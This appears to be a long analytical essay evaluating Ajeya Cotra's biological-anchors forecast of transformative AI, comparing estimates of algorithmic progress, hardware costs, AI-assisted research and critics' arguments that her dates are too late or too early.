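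Epoch AI tested something close to this in November 2026. It gave real tasks from its own work to six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which led its index of AI capabilities. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. So none of them is yet Cotra's "virtual human", a program that can do any job a person can do remotely. But she thought a less capable program might also transform the economy, and it isn't clear whether existing models will do so as businesses learn to use them.

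If they do, Soares was right about running compute. About 10¹³ FLOP per subjective second would have been enough, roughly a thousand times less than Cotra's central figure and at the edge of the range she considered. The lifetime anchor, to which she gave only 5% weight, would also have been the best guide to training compute. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is about 100 times smaller than that anchor's median, but the anchor assumes 2020 algorithms, and a hundredfold gain in algorithmic efficiency would account for the difference.

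The evidence so far goes against the bolder claim, that a machine can learn with less computation than a growing child. The training run in the table takes about 120 times as much computation as a brain performs by age 32, and a person reading its training text at four words a second would need about 160,000 years. Developers have trained models with well over a human lifetime of computation, and none meets Epoch AI's standard. People learn from far less, so a method that would prove Soares right may exist, but nobody has demonstrated one.

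Yudkowsky's guess that GPT-3's design would stall near the level of GPT-4 remains untested. Models are now far more capable than GPT-4, but developers have also changed how they train them, and nobody has built a network close to the size of a brain. The failures in Epoch AI's test don't show that Cotra was right about size either, because the models may be too small, or they may lack practice on long tasks or a better way of learning. A single success would be much more informative. If a model that ran on less than 10¹⁵ FLOP per subjective second could do the ordinary range of remote jobs as well as the people who now hold them, human-level intelligence would not need as much running compute as a brain.

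## How much new ideas matter, and whether a trend can stand for them

Soares's second reason for thinking Cotra's dates were too late was that new ideas might matter a great deal, especially over 50 years. Carlsmith answered in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that Cotra's report already adjusts for algorithmic progress. That adjustment was probably too small. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would make training 1.2 to 1.4 times more efficient each year, while most later estimates are between 2 and 10 times, and some are higher. Her rates are also for steady improvement, whereas Soares seems to have had rarer, larger discoveries in mind.

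### What the adjustment covers

Cotra described two kinds of algorithmic progress in a passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints. Researchers make steady gains by refining network designs and learning methods. They may also make a "breakthrough" that makes it broadly feasible to train a transformative model when doing so had been impossible or astronomically expensive. The halving times in her model come from data on steady gains.

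Soares's remarks to Carlsmith suggest he was thinking of breakthroughs. According to a summary of one of his replies, he didn't think AGI was definitely close, but felt he would have no right to be indignant if the remaining problems fell "very quickly once you have one or two more key insights".

Carlsmith's answer has merit because a trend measured over many years already reflects the big ideas of those years. Extending the trend assumes that ideas of about the same importance will keep turning up about as often. This is a reasonable guess over several decades, because discoveries that come early and late average out, but it is a poor guide to any one decade. It also leaves out the possibility of an idea more important than any in the years measured.

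The limits in Cotra's model are harder to defend against Soares's objection. She capped the gain from algorithms at 100-fold to 100,000-fold, depending on the anchor. If the gains start in 2025 and continue at her full rates, they reach those caps between 2045 and 2058. From then until 2070, the model allows no further gains from new ideas, although Soares thought insight mattered most over a period that long.

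### Where Cotra's rate came from

Cotra's main source was Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, which used AlexNet, the leading image-recognition network of 2012, as its baseline. They trained open-source image classifiers from later years, stopped each one when it became as accurate as AlexNet, and counted the operations it had used. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, so the number needed had halved about every 16 months.

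Later networks needed fewer passes through the training pictures, and usually fewer operations per picture. The total gain depends partly on how efficiently AlexNet's developers trained it. If they had stopped after 62 passes, Hernandez and Brown would have measured a 30-fold gain instead of a 44-fold one.

Cotra also cited software for solving mixed integer programs, a class of optimization problems. On fixed hardware, its running time halved about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. According to Christiano, her adviser, an older survey of six areas of computing suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

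Cotra started from these figures but chose longer halving times, of two to three and a half years. Researchers had worked directly on image recognition and could check every idea against a simple score. Nobody could do that for a transformative model, so progress would have to come from ideas that happened to carry over from other tasks. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Cotra had studied this input least, and so expected many readers to change it.

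Even without this adjustment, the AlexNet figure would have given only 1.7-fold progress a year. Scott Alexander blames this input most for the forecast's late date. He argues on Astral Codex Ten that matching AlexNet was too easy a task. Researchers had already found most of the simple improvements, while the most advanced AI still had much more room to improve.

### Measuring progress in language models

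Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analyzed about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023. All of them had scores for predicting the next word in standard collections of text. The researchers assumed that a model's error follows a scaling law:

error = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β.

N is the effective number of parameters, D is the effective amount of training data, and A, B, α and β are constants. N and D are each the actual figure multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the year of publication, so a newer model counts as larger than an older one with the same number of parameters. Fitting the formula to the scores shows how fast these factors must have grown.

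Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, which means algorithms improved nearly threefold a year. The 95% confidence interval ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or from about 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Over nine years, the central estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain, but they warned that no comparison in their data showed even a 10,000-fold gain. Algorithms and training runs also improved together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

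The Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the network design that nearly all language models now use. One estimate is that it reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about sevenfold, equivalent to almost two years of ordinary progress. A trend can easily accommodate an idea of that size.

### Gains that grow with the training run

The Transformer may have been worth much more than that. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT removed improvements one at a time from a small modern Transformer and measured how much extra compute it then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than a factor of two. Together they made the network 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the main type of language network before the Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold gain, so the improvements partly overlapped.

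The researchers then trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the Transformer in these experiments was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

Extending the two curves to the compute levels of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from switching to early Transformers. Rebalancing parameters and data as Hoffmann's team at DeepMind recommended multiplies that by 3.7, and the other improvements multiply it by another 2.6. The total gain since 2012 is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The switch to Transformers and the rebalancing account for 88% of the total, measured in orders of magnitude.

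These results mean that a trend of steady algorithmic progress doesn't require a steady supply of new ideas. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum essay, describes a hypothetical case in which researchers adopt the Transformer in 2018 and then have no new ideas until 2025. As their training runs grow, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM becomes ten times larger. A method like that of Ho and colleagues would then record about 40% algorithmic progress a year, although the algorithm hadn't changed. Similarly, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, one series of modern models improves by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary Transformers of the same date.

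In Cotra's model, affordable effective compute is M × P × A, and the algorithmic gain A depends only on the date. If the gain also depends on the size of the training run, A will grow more slowly when spending growth slows. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that efficiency doubles only about every 13 months if training runs stay at 10¹⁸ FLOP, compared with every eight months in Ho and colleagues' work.

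This evidence supports part of Soares's claim, since one new design may account for most of a decade's measured progress. It also weakens the case that insight can substitute for compute, because the design showed its full value only after researchers built much larger networks. Gundlach's team thinks such ideas can look unimpressive in small experiments, so developers may overlook them.

The 352-fold figure is uncertain because the team trained its LSTMs with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and extrapolated the results by about five orders of magnitude. Over that distance, a small error in the slope of either curve becomes a large error in the gain. The team's total gain is also 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, and better training data might explain some of the difference.

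### Better data

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated improvements in data from improvements in models. They took one published method for building and training a model and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations. Six years of better data reduced the compute needed to reach the same score on a set of fairly easy tests 12-fold, and six years of better training methods reduced it 3.7-fold. These gains also overlapped, so using the newest method and the newest data together reduced compute by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the whole period, instead of the 44-fold that multiplying the two would suggest.

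The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. By 2025, researchers were choosing pages with programs trained to predict which text would improve a model. Patel and Han think that careful selection may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poor text too. They also warn against concluding that work on models was unimportant, because much of it prevented large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that hardly shows in experiments at 10¹⁹ FLOP or less.

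The cost of matching GPT-2 gives a rough check. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a recent program that does as well on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and cost $73 to train. The essay suggests that this drop of about 600-fold in seven years might break down into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from better use of the chips, and 8-fold from better data. The gains other than hardware come to about 1.9-fold a year.

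The essay also estimates that, apart from the Transformer itself, core learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. This is close to the rate Cotra assumed, so her number may have been about right for learning algorithms in the narrow sense. But her forecast depended on how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of performance fell, whatever the cause, and better data also reduces that compute.

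### Catching up with an existing model

The highest estimate comes from MIRI, Soares's institute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of several levels of ability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them, to estimate how fast the requirement fell. The weighted average of these rates is a 60-fold fall per year, and the median is 16-fold. The post's overall guess for the following year is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

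Such trend lines are often fitted to only a few models. Epoch AI points out that at one level of ability, the method gave an efficiency gain of 30,000-fold a year. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold gain in a month, which would compound to 5¹², or about 240 million-fold, in a year. The difference may only show that xAI trained Grok 4 less efficiently than OpenAI trained GPT-5.

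Repeating a result is also easier than achieving it first. Developers can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's performance and took 3% as much compute to train. Estimates of a small model's training compute usually leave out the compute used to train the large one. Such estimates are useful for predicting how soon other developers will match a leading model, but Cotra was forecasting the first transformative model, which would have no more capable model to copy.

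### Why the estimates differ

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a broader measure of ability. It puts the results of many tests on a single scale, so it can compare models that were never given the same test. Its main estimate is sixfold progress a year, and another statistical method gives 20-fold.

| Source | What it measures | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | Training a transformative model | 1.2 to 1.4 |
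| Patel and Han | Easy tests, small models, 2019 to 2025 | 1.6 |
| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | Matching AlexNet, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Predicting text, growing training runs, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | Predicting text, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Many tests of ability | 6 |
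| MIRI | Catching up with existing models, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 |

The low figures mostly come from small models or easy tasks. The high ones include some of what developers do after a model has learned to predict text, such as training it to follow instructions or to reason. They may also be too high, because developers can prepare models for well-known tests without making them much better at other work.

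*The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates algorithmic progress of about threefold a year, but in the cost of running a finished model. The matching figure therefore doesn't independently support Ho and colleagues' estimate of training efficiency.

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, now guesses that the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year once all training is included, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. In the same Epoch AI article, he says this estimate seems odd because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs. They came out almost six years apart, so tenfold progress a year would make the newer model about a million times as efficient. Better data and gains that grow with scale explain part of this, but he isn't sure they explain all of it.

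Even the lower estimates are a problem for Cotra's limits. At threefold a year, progress would reach the 1,000-fold limit for the medium-horizon anchor in a little over six years, and at tenfold a year it would take three. Progress on a transformative model might be slower than on today's tests, as Cotra argued, but it would have to be much slower to stay within her limit until the 2040s.

### When no amount of compute will do

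Some new methods do things that older ones couldn't do at any affordable scale. Christiano gave an example from computer chess in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He said that modern software would have let somebody win the 1995 world computer championship while spending about 50 times less on computation, and modern hardware more than 1,000 times less. Hardware mattered more by that measure, but software mattered far more for playing as well as a program from 2015, because the 1995 program could hardly reach that level however much computation it had.

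How much compute an idea saves therefore depends on the target. If the methods of 2020 could train a transformative model with some enormous amount of compute, as Cotra assumed, a new idea reduces that amount, and her adjustment can represent the reduction, at least in principle. If no amount of compute would be enough with those methods, there is no original requirement to reduce. Cotra left a 10% chance that the requirement was higher than all her anchors, but a steady yearly gain doesn't describe an idea that makes an impossible project feasible.

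In the same discussion, Cannell said he thought that important advances tend to change how quickly performance improves with scale, and that most of the uncertainty about AGI comes from such changes. The later experiments with LSTMs and Transformers fit his description of important advances well.

But Carl Shulman, another commenter, thought forecasters should give compute the most attention. It had grown by many orders of magnitude, while human work on AI had grown by only a few, and attempts to separate their effects generally found that hardware had contributed more. He thought much software progress consisted of adapting programs to use better hardware. Vanessa Kosoy replied that slow growth in the number of researchers is no reason to ignore new algorithms, because even a constant number of researchers can produce a constant stream of them.

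Shulman's view counts against treating insight as a separate route to AGI. If good ideas usually appear soon after there is enough hardware to make them work, the history of compute already reflects much of their timing. His view is a weaker objection to Soares's conclusion, because a forecast based on compute can still be decades too late if it underestimates how much those ideas contribute.

### Would a new paradigm arrive first?

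Yudkowsky expected a change of method too fundamental to express as a yearly gain in efficiency. Astral Codex Ten describes his reason for expecting it fairly soon. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, might produce AGI quickly. If it took until the 2050s, researchers would have decades to look for a better method and would probably find one. Either way, AGI would arrive before Cotra's median date.

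Adding another route to AGI makes an early date more likely, provided that work on it doesn't slow down the first. Suppose Cotra is right that the large training run has a 46% chance of being affordable by 2050. If there is also an independent 30% chance that a different method works by then, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.54 × 0.70 ≈ 62%.

Yudkowsky's argument is a reason to move Cotra's date earlier, but it doesn't show by how much, because the 30% is invented and the argument provides no way to find a better number. Somebody in 1970 could have reasoned the same way about the methods of that time, and 50 years later nobody had built AGI.

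In 2026 Alexander concluded that no such change had occurred. Progress had come mainly from larger training runs and from better algorithms whose value researchers could express as an equivalent amount of compute. He still thought Yudkowsky had been basically right to expect AGI before 2050, because deep learning was advancing faster than Cotra had expected.

### Do reasoning models count?

The best candidate for a new paradigm since 2020 is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for correct results. Patel and Han attribute many of the gains of the last two years to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. In Cotra's framework, only a large gain from algorithms or data can explain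 that improvement.

Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes the shift to reasoning models as comparable to the Transformer, at least on some tests. On difficult science and mathematics questions, early reasoning models did about as well as older models would have done with ten times as much training compute. At a threefold improvement a year, that is about two years of progress. By this measure, reasoning was a large advance but still small enough to fit within a trend.

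The comparison leaves out the extra compute that reasoning models need to answer each question. Developers have partly traded training compute for running compute. The tenfold figure also comes from early models on a few tests. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* counts reasoning and reinforcement learning among the advances that efficiency doesn't really measure, because they change what a model can do.

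Reasoning models probably aren't the paradigm Yudkowsky had in mind. They are still large neural networks that first learn to predict text, and the reinforcement learning that follows was already familiar in 2020. Cotra used AlphaStar, which learned partly by that method, as one of her main examples, and her effective horizon length describes how long a model runs before it gets feedback. The new training fits within her framework, though her yearly rate was too low to allow for it.

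It does fit Soares's more modest statement that insight might have "a big role to play". Developers found a better use for known methods, and the gain equalled years of ordinary progress. But Epoch AI suggests that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, so the idea became valuable only after developers had built much larger networks.

### When AI speeds up AI research

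AI can also help produce the new ideas. Tom Davidson added this possibility to Cotra's forecast in 2023. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), his model keeps her method for estimating the compute requirement. But it divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks, and AI can perform more of them as effective compute grows. This increases the amount of research, which makes effective compute grow even faster.

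An important input to the model is how much more effective compute it takes to go from automating 20% of tasks to automating all of them. Partial automation has limited benefits because people still have to do the rest. If a project takes ten weeks and AI can instantly do eight weeks of the work, the project still takes two weeks. Automating those last two weeks of work would make a much greater difference. Including the feedback from automation moved the median date from 2053 to 2043, and it moves to 2030 when the model uses growth rates measured since then.

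Epoch AI explains that progress in AI software could keep accelerating by itself if research improves efficiency enough. Suppose that doubling all the research ever done multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. If AI does all the research and more efficient software provides proportionally more AI researchers, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last when r is above 1, and more time when r is below 1. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

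Some estimates of r assume threefold algorithmic progress a year, so a true rate of tenfold would make r several times larger. But if much of the past gain came from larger training runs, the estimates overstate researchers' contribution, and even millions of AI researchers might make slow progress without more compute. Ho thinks this makes runaway progress less likely than he used to believe, although he doesn't rule it out.

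When Carlsmith asked Soares about this feedback, Soares replied that his views neither strongly rely on it nor strongly rule it out, according to the summary in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* He thought that once AI could contribute significantly to AI research, AGI would be so close that the feedback might only determine whether the last stage took three months or three years. Davidson's model therefore gives a different reason from Soares's to think Cotra's date is too late, and both reasons could be right.

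By 2026 AI was doing a substantial amount of research work. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported that the company's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' work for each day of human work. The company said it had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, though, people had intervened in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

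OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) followed in November. Agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks researchers gave them. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running finished models.

These figures cover tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, and people presumably choose tasks they expect agents to handle. They don't mean that AI has automated 46% of AI research. The share of research automated is closer to the quantity in Davidson's model. OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably be slower than such measures suggest, because the work that agents can't do becomes the bottleneck. Its researchers were running more experiments than before, but they also had much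 more compute.

Epoch AI found some evidence of faster work outside the company's own reports, in the public record of changes to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Contributors added code that represented a very high level of effort on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

So far, agents have carried out research more than they have directed it. In OpenAI's September figures, high-level planning was a minimal share of what agents wrote, and people still decided which ideas to pursue. Agents may be better able to speed up work on data, where they can train models on different collections of text and compare the results. Patel and Han found that better data had contributed more than better training methods, so faster testing could matter a good deal even if people keep supplying the ideas.

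## Reasons the forecast could be too early

Some critics think Cotra's dates are too early. Two of their objections could move her median from 2052 to around 2100 or later. One is that the methods of 2020 may be unable to produce general intelligence at all, and the other is that computers may stop getting cheaper long before she expected. Other objections matter less than they seem to. Correcting the evolution anchor hardly affects the median, and Ege Erdil's case for slow automation gives a date slightly earlier than Cotra's.

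### The environment missing from the evolution anchor

Cotra's evolution anchor counts only the computation in animals' nervous systems, which she put at 10⁴¹ FLOP. Nuño Sempere objected that this isn't enough to rerun evolution. Nervous systems respond to their surroundings, so a computer would have to simulate the surroundings too, just as a program that learns Go needs a board to play on. He didn't know how large the underestimate was, but thought it could be many orders of magnitude.

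Cotra's report considers how much computation environments need. For a model that works on text, code or video, the environment takes almost no computation. Programs that play video games use roughly as much computation as the games themselves, and she saw no reason for environments to grow faster than models. If a model has to deal with other intelligent creatures, they can be copies of itself. These arguments are good for training a modern network but weaker for repeating evolution, which took place in a much richer world than a video game.

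The computation needed to simulate a world depends on how detailed that world has to be. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects the published estimates. Running the hardware for the game Minecraft for a billion years would take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and running a supercomputer's simulation of the atmosphere for as long would take 4 × 10²⁹. Both are negligible next to 10⁴¹. One blogger instead imagined simulating every atom in ten billion people, then multiplied by a million to cover other life and the surroundings. At one operation per atom per second, the total is 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt thought one operation per atom was far too few and the factor of a million was arbitrary.

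Suppose instead that simulating the environment takes as much compute as simulating the brains, 10²⁵ FLOP/s. That would only double the anchor. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10¹⁴ square meters, so each ten-by-ten-meter square would get 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, about four times what Minecraft needs. That might be enough for animals the size of people. But the typical ancestor in Cotra's estimate is more like a worm, and with 10²¹ worms alive at a time, there would be only 10,000 FLOP/s to simulate each one's surroundings. Simulating a detailed environment for every worm, at 10¹¹ FLOP/s each, would raise the total to about 10⁴⁸ FLOP.

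Erdil, who has written for Epoch AI, based his estimate on energy instead. The Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year, and Landauer's principle limits how many bits that energy could erase. After large deductions for waste, he arrived at 10⁴⁵ FLOP over a billion years, 10,000 times Cotra's figure. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit with biological efficiency. Their upper bounds were about 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using the efficiency of a human body and 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using that of a human brain, both slightly below Cotra's estimate.

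Those bounds are hard to reproduce. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule. At that rate, a billion years of the Earth's energy budget gives 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP. The lower totals must depend on other inputs, which their report doesn't explain. They also acknowledge that the energy method probably leaves out the energy needed to simulate the environment, because simulating a physical process can take more energy than the process itself.

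The evolution anchor could rise further if evolution was lucky to produce intelligence on Earth. Intelligent observers only find themselves on planets where evolution produced them, so Earth's history doesn't show how often evolution fails. If it usually fails, a rerun might need many attempts. Erdil estimated that this adds as many as six orders of magnitude to the compute required. The increase may be zero if the abilities that matter for general intelligence all evolved within the last ten million years, since very improbable steps would normally be much farther apart.

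None of this changes Cotra's median date much. Even with her allowance for better algorithms, a developer in 2050 can afford only about 10³⁶ FLOP, 100,000 times less than the evolution anchor's median requirement. The anchor therefore adds very little to her probability for 2050, whether or not it includes the environment. She gives it a weight of 10%, so putting it out of reach would lower her 78% probability for 2100 by less than ten percentage points. The objection is a stronger challenge to Karnofsky's claim that the method bounds the date, because a figure that omits most of the resources available to evolution isn't a safe upper bound.

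### Whether current designs can scale

Cotra assumed that researchers could probably build a transformative model from 2020 designs within a few years of trying, given an amount of computation somewhere between that of a human lifetime and that of evolution. She wrote that her model wouldn't be useful to anyone who thought this improbable. In *A review of the Bio Anchors report* (2022), Jennifer Lin doubted that the designs of 2022 would scale to general intelligence. If they can't, no amount of computation would be enough to build a transformative model from them.

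Having a computer search through possible designs, as evolution did, may not get around this problem, because somebody first has to specify which designs to search. Lin argued that nobody knows how to specify a set that includes the brain. The brain's wiring is complicated, carries signals backward as well as forward, and changes during an animal's life. The rules by which the brain's state changes from moment to moment also seem more complicated than those of artificial networks. The search can't find the right design if the set excludes it, and may never reach it if the set is too broad. Lin suggested that the computation needed to check every design in a suitable set could serve as an upper bound, but she didn't estimate it.

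This objection could move the date further than any other. A commenter replying to Lin's review attributed the disagreement to differing intuitions. As the commenter understood it, Lin thought there was about a 50% chance that the brain's design was both outside the range of current algorithms and too hard to find by imitating evolution. Cotra put the chance at 10%, and the commenter thought even 5% was generous. If the 10% that Cotra reserved for requirements above all her anchors is raised to 50%, and her other weights shrink in proportion, the chance of transformative AI falls to 26% by 2050 and 43% by 2100, which puts the median after 2100.

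That calculation assumes nobody finds a better method in the meantime. Lin could imagine the necessary breakthroughs taking much more than 30 years. Yudkowsky also doubted that 2020 methods would be enough, but he expected their replacements to arrive before Cotra's date. An argument that the forecast is too early therefore needs a reason to expect new methods to come slowly, as well as doubts about current ones. Lin's reasons for expecting slow progress were no firmer than Yudkowsky's for expecting the new methods soon.

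Part of Lin's technical case was also narrow because it relied on results about simple networks without memory. She acknowledged in a later discussion that she had no crisp argument against scaling up networks with memory.

Progress since 2022 has mostly been evidence against her view. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten concluded that the scaling laws had mostly held. The best evidence for her view is that current models' abilities are so uneven. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* writes that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has proved inefficient, which is partly why the resulting skills are much less general than people expected. The commenter didn't think this made Cotra's method invalid. Uneven skills could mean that current designs have a fundamental limit, or that models need more training on a wider range of tasks, which would raise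 the compute requirement but keep it finite.

### If computers stop getting cheaper

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's forecast is mostly an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's Law will continue. Moore's Law is the long trend toward denser chips, but people often also use the name for the falling price of computation. Cotra expected that a dollar would eventually buy almost nine million times as much computation as in 2020. The improvements in silicon chips that she could foresee accounted for only a factor of 144. The rest would have to come from improvements nobody could yet identify, or from new technologies such as optical computing.

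Cotra's model gives these probabilities for different limits on hardware, with her other inputs unchanged:

| Total improvement in computation per dollar | Chance of transformative AI by 2100 |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| 864-fold | 52% |
| 86,400-fold | 66% |
| 8.6 million-fold | 78% |

Each tenfold improvement adds six or seven percentage points, as we should expect when the compute requirement could fall almost anywhere across 20 orders of magnitude. If hardware improved only 144-fold, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 would be a little under 50%, so the median would move to just after 2100.

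At Cotra's rate, computation per dollar reaches 144 times its 2020 level in about 2038. If it stopped improving then, training at the medium-horizon anchor's median requirement would become affordable in the late 2090s instead of 2044. The delay would be this long because spending and algorithms would reach their limits by 2045, and after that only economic growth would increase the budget.

But this delay depends as much on Cotra's 1,000-fold limit on algorithmic progress as on the end of hardware progress. Without the algorithmic limit, the date would be about 2049, even if the compute requirement kept halving only every two years, which is slower than most later estimates. An early end to hardware progress would therefore postpone transformative AI by half a century only if algorithms stopped improving soon afterward.

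Scott Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that a forecast can be useful even if it depends on many background assumptions, such as continued hardware progress or no meteor hitting the Earth. By 2026 he expected AGI to arrive before Moore's Law broke down. The meteor comparison is too generous, since chip progress had already slowed before Cotra wrote and nobody knows where most of the improvement she expected would come from. But Alexander accepted nostalgebraist's broader point that a complicated model can depend on one or two poorly supported numbers. Nostalgebraist had briefly mentioned algorithmic progress as another example. Cotra's estimate of it turned out to matter more than her hardware estimate, and it made her date too late.

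Rising factory costs could also stop compute prices from falling. A commenter on *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* forecast that a chip factory would cost more than the world's annual output by 2080, starting from a plant that TSMC opened in 2020 for $17 billion. If the cost doubles every four years, a leading factory would cost about $1.1 trillion in 2044, more than twice what Cotra thought anyone would pay for a training run that year. The industry could still pay for such a plant if it served enough customers, but the trend would become hard to sustain decades before 2080. This matters most if transformative AI requires a lot of compute, because a smaller amount could be affordable before then.

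### What the tournament's forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament led to a similarly late date, without disputing how much computation a transformative model needs. Its superforecasters expected higher chip prices and much lower spending than Cotra did. Besides their median forecasts, Hadshar entered the most aggressive and most conservative values they considered plausible into Cotra's model:

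| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | 8% | 46% | 78% | About 2050 |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | About 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | About 2090 |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | After 2100 |

The superforecasters' median forecast of spending on the largest training run is about $300 million in 2050, while Cotra's limit for that year is about $510 billion. Cotra asked what a rich company would pay for a transformative model and worked backward. Many of the tournament's forecasters instead estimated the current cost and raised it modestly. That method makes sense for an ordinary expense, but not for one that companies think could transform the economy.

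The chip price estimates differ partly because the tournament asked for a chip's retail price, while Cotra's 2022 estimate allowed for large companies paying a half to a third as much. The tournament's experts in AI and other global risks gave inputs closer to hers, but these led to similar dates, except for their most aggressive set of inputs, which gave a 51% chance of transformative AI by 2050.

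Some of the superforecasters' inputs were wrong within a year. Epoch AI estimated that by 2023 computation was cheaper than their 90% range for 2024 allowed, and the largest training run had cost more than their median for 2024. It also estimated that better algorithms halved the compute requirement every nine months, compared with the superforecasters' 19 months. Cotra's forecast of a $1 billion run by 2025 still looked high in 2023, but in 2026 Astral Codex Ten judged that her growth rates for spending and chip prices had been close to what happened. The forecasts for 2050 could still turn out to be right, but the 2090 date starts from prices and budgets that are already out of date.

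The superforecasters' direct answers about AI, which were even more skeptical, were inconsistent. They gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070, but gave the same jump in world output only a 3% chance by 2100. About 26% of them gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, yet 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. They had earned their reputations on much shorter-range forecasts, and nobody had tested their accuracy on forecasts spanning several decades.

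### From a trained model to a changed economy

Cotra estimates when someone could afford to train a transformative AI system, but the system would then have to do enough work to transform the economy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) that this requires AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They divide the path to such AI into necessary steps and multiply the probabilities to get a chance below 1%. Cotra's best guess gives roughly a 30% chance of transformative AI by 2043.

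Multiplying many probabilities gives a small number. If ten steps each have a 60% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is only 0.6%. The method works if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded and if no step can be skipped. People can easily set the later probabilities too low, because AI that has already overcome several obstacles is more likely to overcome the next. The standard is also stricter than Cotra's, since AI could have as much impact as the industrial revolution while people still did many jobs more cheaply than AI could.

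In 2025, Erdil expected the full automation of remote work, or jobs that people can do from home, to take about 20 years, with a 30% chance that it would happen within ten. He estimated that these jobs pay about $20 trillion a year worldwide. The chipmaker Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years at its past exponential growth rate. But since early 2023, its annualized revenue had grown by a steady $20 billion or so each quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries. Erdil assumed growth between these two rates, noting that internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew about ten times more slowly.

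Nvidia's revenue measures automation only indirectly, because it shows what companies spend on AI chips rather than how much work AI does. Erdil's second argument, about the computation needed to run AI, is closer to Cotra's method. It relies on Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with things people find easy, because evolution has made human brains very good at them. He estimated that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the kind of online research AI agents do. He expected computers' speed advantage to keep shrinking as AI took on harder work.

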